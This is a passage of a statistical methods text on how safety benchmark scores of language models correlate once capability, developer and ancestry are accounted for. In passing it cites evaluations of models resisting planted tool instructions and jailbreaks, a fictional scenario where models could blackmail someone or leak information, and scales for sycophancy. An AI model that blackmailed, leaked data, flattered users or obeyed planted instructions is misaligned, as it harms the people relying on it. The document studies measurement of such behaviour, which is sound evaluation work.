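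Adjusting for the chat model's capability score can therefore remove part of a recipe's effect from the estimate. Suppose a recipe raises a secure-coding score by 8 points. It adds 3 points directly and 5 by raising capability by 10 points, because each capability point adds half a point to the secure-coding score. After adjusting for the chat model's capability, the analyst will find an effect of only 3 points. This correctly estimates the direct effect, but a developer choosing a recipe usually wants to know the total effect of 8 points.

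The adjustment can also create a spurious effect. Suppose another developer trains its models on the format of the capability test, which adds 10 points to their capability scores but no real ability. Their safety scores stay the same, but the adjustment predicts scores 5 points higher, so the models look less safe than they are. If this happens on two safety tests, the same models' adjusted scores will be too low on both, which will raise the partial correlation.

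The choice of capability measure can matter a great deal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on five harmless datasets, two of which required single-letter or single-word answers. The models became more accurate on those two tasks, but some then answered harmful requests with single characters too. The classifier Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Adjusting for accuracy on the new task would make the supposed loss of safety look worse, since accuracy had risen. A measure of coherence would be more informative. In one of the Qwen models, Llama Guard labelled more answers harmful as the text became less coherent.

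The base model's capability score avoids these errors because the recipe can't affect a test taken before post-training. Across the four instruction-tuned Olmo 3 models, BBQ accuracy and HarmBench scores had a correlation of -0.67, which came entirely from the choice of recipe. The correlation was about -0.64 after adjusting for the finished models' MMLU scores, and -0.88 after adjusting for the base model, which here just means comparing models of the same size. Adjusting for the base model removes only the effect of size, while adjusting for MMLU also removes some of the recipe's effect, because the Think recipe raised MMLU. Four models are too few to estimate either adjusted correlation reliably, but they show how much the result can depend on which score is used.

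Developers of closed models rarely publish base scores, and a base model may do badly on a test because it doesn't follow the answer format. Adjusting for the base score also doesn't account for capability added in post-training, so two safety scores could still correlate because some recipes teach better reasoning, which helps on both tests. That contribution belongs in an estimate of the recipes' total effect, but an analyst asking whether one safety property affects another needs to adjust for both the recipe and the finished model's capability. Adjusting for the chat score alone would introduce collider bias, because base ability and the recipe both affect it. Among models with equal chat scores, those with weaker bases tend to have had recipes that raised capability more.

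### Holding the base model fixed

Jin and colleagues went further in controlling for the base model, which they treated as a common confounder of all capabilities. They used scores on six tests for over 1,500 models on a public leaderboard.

The researchers first grouped the models by base model. Within each group, they used independent component analysis, which looks for independent sources of variation that could combine to produce the observed scores. They then searched for an ordering of three underlying capabilities in which earlier ones could affect later ones but not the reverse. They required the same formula to convert capabilities into test scores for every base model, but let the strength of each causal link between capabilities vary by base model.

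The chain from general problem-solving to instruction following to mathematics fit best. A one-point rise in the instruction-following factor increased the mathematics factor by about 0.3 points in the two Llama groups and by 0.5 to 0.6 points in the two Qwen groups.

This result rests on the doubtful assumption that each independent source acts directly on only one capability. It also assumes that test scores are linear combinations of a few capabilities and that the causal links run in the same direction for every base model. The researchers chose the four bases partly by how well they fitted. They started with five that had similar score patterns and left out Qwen2-7B because omitting it gave the closest fit. When Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis with two additional bases, the first factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, though the link from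 instruction following to mathematics held up better.

They also tested that second link by fine-tuning four base models on roughly 500 instruction-following examples. Instruction following improved in all four. Scores on the hardest MATH problems rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but Llama-3-8B stayed at 5% and Gemma-2-9B fell from 13% to 12%. The experiment therefore supports the link only for the Qwen models, and the researchers point out that even these may have become better at presenting answers rather than at mathematics.

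All six tests measure capabilities, so the study provides no direct evidence about links between safety properties. But an analyst could apply its simplest step to safety scores without accepting the causal model. For each base model, the analyst would average its fine-tuned versions' scores on each safety benchmark, subtract those averages from each version's scores, and then correlate the remainders across all versions of all the base models. This removes differences between base models, so the remaining correlation reflects what happened after pretraining. The method requires several fine-tuned versions of each base model, tested on the same safety benchmarks.

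### When the capability measure is imperfect

Suppose two safety scores each have a correlation of 0.7 with true capability and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If we could adjust for true capability, the partial correlation would be zero.

In practice, we adjust for a measured score. If its reliability is ρ, its correlation with each safety score falls from r to r√ρ. Putting this into the formula for partial correlation gives

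$$r_{xy\cdot c}=\frac{r^2(1-\rho)}{1-r^2\rho}$$

With r = 0.7 and a reliability of 0.8, the result is 0.098/0.608, or about 0.16. This correlation comes entirely from the part of capability that our measure does not capture, even though it makes the two safety scores seem related at equal capability.

| Reliability of the capability measure | Partial correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
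| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |

Adding more models makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error. With about 150 independent models, a partial correlation of 0.16 would be statistically significant.

If we know the reliability, we can correct for it:

$$r_{xy\cdot C}=\frac{\rho\,r_{xy}-r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(\rho-r_{xc}^2)(\rho-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

With the true reliability of 0.8, the corrected value in our example is zero, as it should be. If we assumed a reliability of 0.7 instead, we would get -0.16 and might report a trade-off between the two safety properties. It is therefore better to try a range of plausible reliabilities than to rely on one.

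A second capability measure can help estimate reliability. If two measures are equally good and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them equals the reliability of each. Averaging two such measures, each with a reliability of 0.8, gives a score with a reliability of 0.89, which reduces the leftover correlation in the example from 0.16 to about 0.10.

Reliability here means how closely the score follows the capability that matters for the safety tests, not just whether repeating the test gives the same result. MMLU may rank models consistently but still be a poor measure of how well they use tools. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own adjustment, which used only tests of knowledge and reasoning, not of tool use or planning.

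A single score may also miss some kinds of capability. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and Hao, 2023) found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling), which related differently to model size and instruction tuning. If two safety tests both depend on comprehension but the capability score mostly reflects reasoning, the tests will still be correlated after the adjustment. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the first principal component is largely a proxy for model size. If so, adjusting for it would do little to account for differences in ability between models of the same size.

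Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, give some idea of how large the error can be. They analysed over 4,000 models on the leaderboard that Jin and colleagues used, and estimated a general capability factor after accounting for noise and for differences between the people and organisations that submitted the models. The ranking by this factor correlated at 0.86 with the published ranking. About 90% of the models in the published top tenth were also in the factor's top tenth, but only one model was in the top 1% of both rankings. If we treated their factor as true capability, the published scores would have a reliability of about 0.86², or 0.74. In our example, adjusting for scores with that reliability would leave a correlation of 0.20.

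### Capability, release date and safety work

shash42 suggested that newer models are both more capable and better trained for safety. If so, adjusting for capability can remove a correlation that capability didn't cause.

Suppose that both safety scores depend on the quality of safety training, with a correlation of 0.7 each, and that capability affects neither. Training quality and capability have both improved across the industry over time, so they have a correlation of 0.89 with each other. The two safety scores again have a correlation of 0.49 with each other and about 0.63 with measured capability, and their partial correlation is again 0.16.

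These are the same figures as in the example with the imperfect measure, where capability was the only cause. Capability could explain most of the original correlation, but better recipes would explain the fall from 0.49 to 0.16 equally well, and an analyst cannot tell the two cases apart from these three correlations alone.

Adding release date to the adjustment helps only if some models of similar capability came out at different times. Progress in small models has produced some such pairs. In *Safetywashing*, for example, Llama-3 8B Instruct had a capability score of 1.10, close to the 1.21 of Llama-2 70B Chat, a much larger model from the previous generation. Capability can't explain much of any difference in safety between these two, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as the recipe, the pretraining data or the size. An analyst can separate date from capability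 reasonably well if most of the panel consists of such pairs, but if capability and date have a correlation of 0.89, each estimated effect has about five times the variance it would have if they were uncorrelated.

Release date is only a rough proxy for how much safety work went into a model. Two developers that release models in the same month may have used very different amounts of refusal data, so an analyst should also use recipe records where they exist.

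### A procedure for released models

An analyst should first report the raw and partial correlations, the number of models, and each safety score's correlation with capability. Readers can then check the adjustment and repeat it with a different assumed reliability. The difference between the raw and partial correlations narrows the possible explanations but seldom leaves just one.

| Effect of the adjustment | Possible explanations |
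|---|---|
| The correlation falls to about zero | Capability links the scores, or safety training improved as capability rose |
| It falls but stays positive | The capability measure is imperfect, or the models share something else, such as refusal data |
| It hardly changes | Capability isn't the main link, or the measure misses the relevant kind of capability |
| It changes sign | Capability was hiding a trade-off, or post-training distorted the capability score |

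The analyst should then repeat the adjustment with a second capability measure with different weaknesses. A chat model's average test score reflects what the finished model can do, but it is also affected by the training recipe. The base model's score and the computing power used in pretraining both avoid that problem. Where published figures were missing, Ren and colleagues estimated computing power as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For chat models, the two measures sometimes gave quite different correlations with safety.

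| Safety test, chat models | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with computing power |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | -0.67 | -0.67 |
| BBQ, questions with no clear answer | -0.37 | -0.18 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks written by people | -0.31 | -0.15 |

The measures agree closely on the two strong relations but not on the weaker ones. Part of the difference may come from which models were included, since figures for computing power were available for only 21 of the 26. If a partial correlation between two safety scores is positive with one measure and near zero with the other, the analyst should report both results.

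Finally, the analyst should repeat the comparison within one model class and release period, such as chat models released within six months of one another. Models from a single family allow an even closer comparison. Within two families, higher capability brought little or no extra safety on the test in *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but lowered the score for avoiding harm by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised capability by 0.61 and avoiding harm by only 0.11.

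Narrow comparisons like these include few models, and those models differ less in capability. The smaller range weakens any correlation between capability and safety, even if each extra point of capability has the same effect. An analyst should therefore compare slopes (the change in safety for each point of capability) as well as correlations. If the slope is similar within several families and across the whole panel, capability is a more plausible explanation for the pooled pattern. If the slope is much flatter within families, as it would be if safer developers also happened to build more capable models, the pooled adjustment probably attributes some of the differences between developers to capability.

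## Estimating developer effects across released models

If two safety scores still correlate among equally capable models, differences between developers may be the reason. To check, an analyst can start with the pooled correlation, compare models from the same developer, and then see how much the result depends on one or two developers. Wang and colleagues did much of this with four tests of AI agents and published enough scores for us to do the rest.

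| Test | What it measures | Models with usable results |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Telling unsafe records of agents' work from harmless ones | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Resisting instructions planted in the output of tools | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Not completing harmful tasks | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Resisting planted instructions during ordinary tasks | 5 |

The 22 models came from nine developers and included six from OpenAI. Eighteen models from eight developers had usable results on the first three tests. Wang and colleagues later expanded the panel to 41 models from 12 developers, using capability scores and two other safety tests. One test gave models the chance to blackmail someone or leak information in a fictional scenario, and the other put harmful requests inside three published jailbreaks.

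### Pooled and within-developer correlations

The pooled correlation is calculated with each model as a separate data point, regardless of developer. Across the 18 models, the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognised as harmless has a Pearson correlation of 0.62 with its InjecAgent score. However, the correlations within developers don't support the conclusion that the two safety properties improve together.

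| Models compared | Number | R-Judge and InjecAgent | R-Judge and AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.00 | +0.66 |
| Meta | 3 | -0.46 | -1.00 |
| Mistral | 3 | -0.98 | +0.97 |
| Amazon | 2 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| These four developers, each model measured from its developer's mean | 14 | -0.21 | +0.11 |
| All models, pooled | 18 | +0.62 | -0.16 |

Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba each had only one model among the 18, so their results can't be used to estimate how safety scores relate within a developer. Amazon's two models are almost no help, because any two points lie on a straight line. Three models from one developer provide little more information.

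A correlation among one developer's models is also informative only if their scores differ by more than chance would produce. OpenAI's six InjecAgent scores all lie between 0.87 and 0.94. With about 270 usable answers per model, chance could account for roughly half of that variation, so a correlation of zero among these models is weak evidence that the two properties are unrelated.

Meta's correlation of -1.00 may arise because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of Meta's three models, had the highest AgentHarm score of all 18 models, and it may have scored well partly because it was bad at using tools.

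In the larger panel, Wang and colleagues computed the rank correlation between capability and safety for each of the six developers with at least four models.

| Developer | Models | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Alibaba | 5 | +0.80 | -0.90 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| Google | 4 | -0.40 | -0.60 |
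| Meta | 4 | -0.40 | -0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | -0.40 | -1.00 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | 30 | +0.26 | -0.14 |

The differing signs don't establish that capability makes Anthropic's models safer and Mistral's less safe, because with four models and no real relation, the rank correlation is exactly 1 or -1 about once in 12 tries. If the models were independent, each average would have a standard error of about 0.2, so neither average is clearly different from zero.

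### Developer fixed effects

A fixed-effects regression combines the within-developer comparisons into one estimate and can adjust for capability at the same time:

$$y_{ij}=\alpha_j+\beta x_{ij}+\gamma c_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

Here x and y are the two safety scores of model i from developer j, and c is the model's capability. The baseline α_j accounts for whatever developer j's models have in common. Fitting these baselines gives the same β as subtracting each developer's mean from every variable, so β depends only on differences between models from the same developer.

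Without the capability term, the fixed-effects regression on the 18 models gives a slope of -0.19 for InjecAgent on R-Judge, compared with 0.52 in a pooled regression. For a model that recognises 10 percentage points more of the harmless records, the pooled regression predicts that it resists about 5 points more of the planted instructions, while the fixed-effects regression predicts about 2 points fewer. The within-developer correlation is -0.21, with a rough 95% interval from -0.7 to 0.45. This interval is too wide to establish a trade-off, but it makes a within-developer correlation as strong as 0.62 unlikely.

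The same technique works with other groupings. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and compared their accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test with how often attacks succeeded. Across the 100 combinations, the correlation was -0.47, so attacks tended to succeed less often where accuracy was higher. After the researchers subtracted the average for each model and each language, the correlation was -0.03. Most of the original correlation therefore came from some models and some languages having both higher accuracy and fewer successful attacks.

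Practices that vary between a developer's own models, such as the amount of refusal data, can still confound the estimate. The regression also assumes that the slope is the same for every developer, but the mixed signs in the table above make this doubtful.

When each developer has few models, estimating the baselines uses many of the degrees of freedom. A panel of 41 models from 12 developers has 27 left after we estimate the baselines and the two slopes, and developers with one model contribute nothing to β. Subtracting the developers' means also removes much of the real variation in the scores but little of the measurement error, so noise has a larger effect. An estimate near zero may then mean only that the remaining differences are too small to measure.

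### Random effects

A random-effects model treats the developers' baselines as draws from a normal distribution and estimates the variance of that distribution, τ². Developers with a single model can then contribute to the estimate of β. In effect, the model subtracts only a fraction θ of each developer's mean from its models' scores:

$$\theta_j=1-\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m_j\tau^2}}$$

Here σ² is the variance between models from the same developer, and m_j is the number of models from developer j. Setting θ to 0 for every developer gives the pooled regression, and setting it to 1 gives fixed effects. When τ² and σ² are equal, θ is 0.29 for a developer with one model, 0.50 for one with three and 0.67 for one with eight.

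With three models per developer, half of each developer's mean therefore stays in the comparison. This causes no bias if the baselines are unrelated to x, which is an assumption of the random-effects model. But if careful developers do well on both tests, their baselines for y are related to x, and some of the confounding remains. An analyst can remove this bias by adding each developer's mean x to the regression. The coefficient on x then equals the fixed-effects slope, and the coefficient on the mean is the difference between the slope across developers and the slope within them.

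Having few developers also makes τ² hard to estimate. Even if we knew 12 developers' true baselines exactly, a 95% interval for τ² would run from half the estimate to nearly three times the estimate.

### Removing one developer at a time

Leaving out one developer at a time and repeating the analysis shows whether the result depends on any single developer. In the 18-model panel, the correlation of 0.62 between R-Judge and InjecAgent scores depends on Meta, whose three models recognised the fewest harmless records and were among the four worst at resisting planted instructions.

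| Developer removed | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Meta | -0.05 |
| Mistral | 0.79 |
| Any one of the other six | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The Spearman correlation, which uses ranks and so limits the influence of extreme scores, is only 0.38 for the same 18 models. Wang and colleagues used ranks throughout and included every model available for each pair of tests.

| Pair of tests | Models | Rank correlation | Range with one developer removed |
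|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | +0.30 | +0.03 to +0.48 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | +0.02 | -0.22 to +0.39 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | -0.33 | -0.51 to -0.23 |

The pair in the middle row had appeared to trade off, with a correlation of -0.64, when the panel had only seven models. Wang and colleagues checked whether the choice of score had hidden the trade-off in the larger panel. They tried four ways of scoring R-Judge, and the trade-off did not reappear under any of them. The strongest correlation was -0.29.

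These ranges show how the result changes when one developer is left out of this panel. They are not confidence intervals, because they don't measure how much the result would vary with a new set of developers. They can also miss a pattern that depends on two similar developers, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

### Resampling whole developers

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data and repeating the calculation on each. If it draws models individually, it treats six OpenAI models as six independent observations. Drawing developers with replacement, and including all of a developer's models each time it is drawn, preserves the relations between those models.

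With eight developers, each is missing from about a third of the bootstrap samples. When Meta is missing, the correlation between R-Judge and InjecAgent will usually be near zero, so an interval from this bootstrap would have to include zero.

Wang and colleagues used this method on their strongest result, a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance after adjusting for capability. Resampling eight developers with replacement gives only 6,435 distinct samples, ignoring order, so the researchers could include all of them. The 95% interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97.

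That interval excludes two models that had the other scores but no usable AgentHarm result. Wang and colleagues tried every combination of AgentHarm scores for these two models on a fine grid, and the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. But if both had scored 0.90, the interval would have run from -0.22 to +0.90. It is therefore safer to treat the result as evidence only about models that can complete the tool-based test.

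Shared grading could also have raised the correlation, since OpenAI models graded both tests. When the researchers replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini, the correlation was still +0.67. They also checked whether models with high AgentHarm scores refuse everything. AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation with over-refusal on XSTest (-0.01), but the check covered only 17 models, too few to rule out a relationship.

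Resampling developers measures uncertainty but doesn't remove confounding. If developers that train on more refusal data do better on both AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, the two scores will be correlated in most of the resamples, and the correlation's confidence interval may exclude zero even if neither of the properties being tested affects the other.

The method also becomes unreliable with few developers, because they can't represent the full range of practices. Wang and colleagues therefore present their interval as a description of how sensitive the result is, not as a formal test.

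Developers may not be independent of one another either. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often pairs drawn from 38 models gave the same wrong answer, corrected so that zero means chance-level agreement. They also compared the models' open-ended writing, using a method based on file compression to find patterns that two texts share. Agreement was 0.167 among the fifth of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among the fifth with the least similar. Nearly all the pairs combined unrelated models, so a bootstrap that treats developers as independent may still give intervals that are too narrow.

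### Why related models count for less than their number

We can estimate how much information an analyst loses when models come in clusters. Suppose x and y are unrelated, and we standardise both to have mean 0 and variance 1. Two models from the same developer have a correlation of ρ₁ on x and ρ₂ on y. The sample correlation depends on the sum of the products x_i y_i. With n independent models, that sum has a variance of n. If each developer has m models, every model has m - 1 relatives, and each relative adds ρ₁ρ₂:

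$$\operatorname{var}\Big(\sum_i x_iy_i\Big)=n\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho_1\rho_2\big]$$

Dividing the number of models by the factor in brackets gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_1\rho_2}$$

For 41 models from 12 developers, the average number of models per developer, m, is about 3.4. If both scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.5 within developers, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + (3.4 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.6. The 41 models then provide about as much information about the correlation as 26 independent models would.

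Uneven cluster sizes reduce the effective sample size further. We can account for this by replacing m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n. In Wang and colleagues' larger panel, OpenAI had eight models and two developers had only one each. The replacement for m is about 4.5, which gives an effective sample size of 22.

Clustering by developer can change whether a correlation is statistically significant. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.34 between capability and jailbreak resistance across 41 models. When they resampled individual models, the interval ran from +0.03 to +0.60, which just excludes zero. With 41 independent models, a correlation of about 0.31 is significant at the 5% level, but with 26 it would have to reach 0.39. If capability and jailbreak resistance both have an intraclass correlation of 0.5 within developers, the observed correlation could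 easily be due to chance.

Clustering reduces the information about a correlation only if it affects both scores. If the models' scores on one test don't depend on their developer, ρ₁ρ₂ is zero and no information is lost. For the average of a single score, the factor is 1 + (m - 1)ρ, so the same 41 models would provide only as much information as about 19 independent ones.

Adding more models from the same developer gives sharply diminishing returns. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 36 Alibaba models in their full panel. If every developer in a panel had that many, and both scores had a clustering of 0.5, each developer's 36 models would count for about four independent ones. The researchers also found 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test couldn't distinguish on any of their eight benchmarks. Of these pairs, 24 were different snapshots or sizes from the same company.

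### Correcting for ancestry

Linguists face a similar problem when they compare languages. Spanish and Portuguese share many features because both descend from Latin, so counting them as independent examples would exaggerate the evidence. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, tested a claim that languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages, the correlation was 0.39, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.44.

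Jäger then fitted a random-effects model with separate correlations between language families and between languages within a family. The model lets both scores vary, so it doesn't have to treat one as the cause of the other. The correlation was 0.58 between families and -0.07 within them.

A family effect still treats all members of a family as equally close, although Spanish is much closer to Portuguese than to Greek. Jäger's final model adds a family tree based on word lists, along which each feature changes at random but tends to return to a typical value. The covariance between languages i and j then declines with the distance t_ij between them on the tree:

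$$\operatorname{cov}(x_i,x_j)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda t_{ij}}$$

Here σ controls the size of the random changes, and λ is the rate at which the feature returns to its typical value. A higher λ makes relatives lose their resemblance sooner. With this model, changes in the number of speakers and the number of sounds had a correlation of -0.04 (interval -0.10 to 0.02). The correlation between families remained 0.58. Jäger attributes the correlation between families to a common cause, probably connected with geography and historical events.

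Some correlations survive this treatment. Languages that add prefixes to words also tend to use prepositions, with a correlation of 0.79 across 422 languages. In the tree model, the correlation was still 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62. The simpler model with only family effects gave an interval from -0.67 to 0.98 for the within-family relation, too wide to show its direction. Since the interval was this wide even with 422 languages, an analyst with 41 language models shouldn't take the lack of a clear within-developer correlation as proof that none exists.

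To apply the method to language models, an analyst needs a measure of how closely they are related. For open models, the weights can help provide one. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether two models were trained separately or share an ancestor. The 21 models it studied had the same architecture as Llama 7B and came from various companies and non-profit organisations, but they formed only six separate families. Grouping these models by developer would miss many of the relations between them.

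Text similarity is an alternative for closed models. We can set the covariance between models i and j directly to τ²S_ij, where S is the similarity that Yax and colleagues compute. This doesn't require a tree, which helps with models like Olmo 3 that learned from several teachers.

Similar behaviour is an imperfect guide to ancestry. On one measure of divergence in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, CodeLlama 7B was further from its parent, Llama 2 7B, than two independently trained models were. Recorded characteristics also explain only part of the similarity between models. In the data that Kim and colleagues analysed, developer, architecture, size and accuracy together explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in how often pairs of models made the same mistake. Analysts should therefore check whether the correlation between safety scores changes when they use different measures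 of ancestry.

### How much developers differ

Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in safety developers account for among models of similar capability. They ranked the models on safety, removed the part of each rank that capability predicted, and compared the remainders for the seven developers with at least three models. The developer accounted for 51% of the remaining variance in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 67% in jailbreak resistance.

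Even if we divided 33 models at random into seven groups, differences between the groups would account for about 19% of the variance on average. After correcting for the number of groups, the effect sizes were 0.34 and 0.57. Removing one developer at a time gave ranges of 0.27 to 0.39 and 0.41 to 0.69, so no single developer accounted for either effect.

DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4.3 and o3-mini had similar capability scores on knowledge tests, but their scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks were 0.19, 0.70 and 0.99, respectively.

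Wang and colleagues say that none of these results are causal. Developers may differ in agent skills, which the capability score leaves out. Each developer contributed few models, and some developers' models covered only a narrow range of capability. The researchers planned each stage after seeing earlier results and describe all the analyses as exploratory. They estimate that, with about 18 models, a true correlation of 0.4 would have had only about a 35% chance of reaching significance.

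Other recent panels also show large differences between developers, although most don't report the variance directly. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested models from ten developers on ten safety policies. The differences between models were barely significant overall (p = 0.04), and no pair differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. But the analysis treated each model's ten policy scores as repeated measurements of the same thing. Average scores ranged from 24% on privacy and impersonation to 96% on misinformation, and this variation counted as noise, which hid much of the difference between models.

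If we instead use each model's average score, more than 90% of the variance is between developers. Anthropic's two models scored 86.2% and 86.0%, for example, and Mistral's scored 70.3% and 69.7%. This estimate doesn't adjust for capability or release date. The Mistral versions date from February 2024, more than a year before the tests, so some of the gap may reflect age.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found that, on its English prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a safety score of 0.56 and its newer GPT-5.5 had a perfect 1.00. The two models from each of four other developers differed by no more than 0.09. OpenAI therefore accounts for about 95% of the variation within developers, and a single estimated effect for OpenAI would not describe either of its models.

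In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) tested whether developers rank in the same order across different behaviours. He gave 18 models from six developers short passages with a gap to fill and options ranging from a good response to a poor one. Fourteen of the scales measured faults such as sycophancy, overconfidence and false balance. Among the five developers with results on every scale, Anthropic was best or second best on 13 of these 14, and Meta was worst on 10.

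Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement between rankings and 1 when they are identical, was 0.527. We can convert it to the average rank correlation between pairs of scales. With k scales, this is

$$\bar r=\frac{kW-1}{k-1}=\frac{14\times0.527-1}{13}\approx0.49$$

A typical pair of scales therefore had a correlation of about 0.49 across developers. We would expect this if some developers do many things that improve their models' behaviour. However, the scales overlap a good deal, since five measure forms of sycophancy and two measure false balance with the scoring reversed.

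Meta's position also depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B. Without that model, Meta would rise from fifth place to third on false balance and on emotional sycophancy. Meta's 70-billion-parameter model did better on false balance than any of the three Anthropic models. Bosnjakovic didn't adjust for capability, so Meta's average is low partly because it includes a small model.

The table below compares the panels. The corrected share estimates how much of the variance lies between developers after allowing for the number of groups. It also roughly estimates the clustering, ρ, in the formula for effective sample size.

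| Panel | Score | Share between developers | Expected from random groups | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Average of ten policies | Over 90% | 47% | About 0.9 |
| *AIR-BENCH Live* | English prompts | 83% | 62% | About 0.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Jailbreak resistance, adjusted for capability | 67% | 19% | 0.57 |
| Wang and colleagues | Avoiding blackmail or leaks, adjusted for capability | 51% | 19% | 0.34 |

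For Bosnjakovic's scales, comparing the spread of the developers' averages with the spread of their models gives corrected shares of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. A clustering of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for a safety score, but estimating it from the panel is better where possible.

### From a developer effect to a particular practice

A developer effect combines everything that sets one developer's models apart, so it doesn't show which practice caused it. For this reason, Bosnjakovic draws no conclusion about particular practices.

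A dated change inside one developer can help, because many of the developer's other practices stay the same. Suppose a developer adds a new set of refusal data in March and changes little else. Its models' average refusal score rises from 70 to 85. Over the same period, comparable models from developers that made no such change rise from 72 to 77. Subtracting the general trend gives

$$(85-70)-(77-72)=10$$

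This is a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that, without the new data, the developer's scores would have risen by the same 5 points as the others' did. Scores from several earlier releases help check this assumption, since the two groups' scores should have moved in parallel before March.

The analyst can then make the same comparison for resistance to planted instructions. If that score rises by 8 points in both groups, the new refusal data probably had little effect on it. If it rises by 8 points more in the group with the new data than in the comparison group, the data may have improved both scores, though the comparison can't show whether one improvement caused the other.

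Bosnjakovic found that newer generations scored better than their predecessors in 26 of 30 comparisons within four developers. For smaller steps, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the newer model scored better in only 12 of 22 comparisons, about what we would expect from chance. Scores therefore seem to improve with major new generations, but developers also change the most in those releases. The move from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, involved a new generation and a different product tier, and Bosnjakovic didn't record what else had changed.

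The two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think are a cleaner case because they differ only in the length of reinforcement learning. We can therefore attribute the large rise in refusals to the longer training with some confidence, but not to any particular part of its data.

Closed developers rarely document a change so precisely. An analyst needs to know when the change happened, which models received it and what else changed with it. It also helps to run the old and new models on the same tests with the same grader, preferably in the same week, because providers can change their filters without changing a model's name. The analyst can also check a score that the practice shouldn't affect. If a model's score on obscure facts rises after a developer adds refusal data, some other change probably contributed.

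A developer may add refusal data because its latest model did unusually badly on a safety test. If part of that bad result was chance, the next model will probably do better even if the new data has no effect, so comparing the two models can mislead. Comparing the new model with the average of several earlier models reduces this problem.

One developer's change doesn't directly measure how much scores vary from release to release. The analyst can estimate this variation by repeating the calculation for each of the other developers as if they had made the same change in the same month. If the real change produces the largest result among 12 developers, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 12, assuming each developer was equally likely to rank first. The evidence would be stronger if several developers adopted the same practice at different times and each one's scores rose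 soon after its own change.
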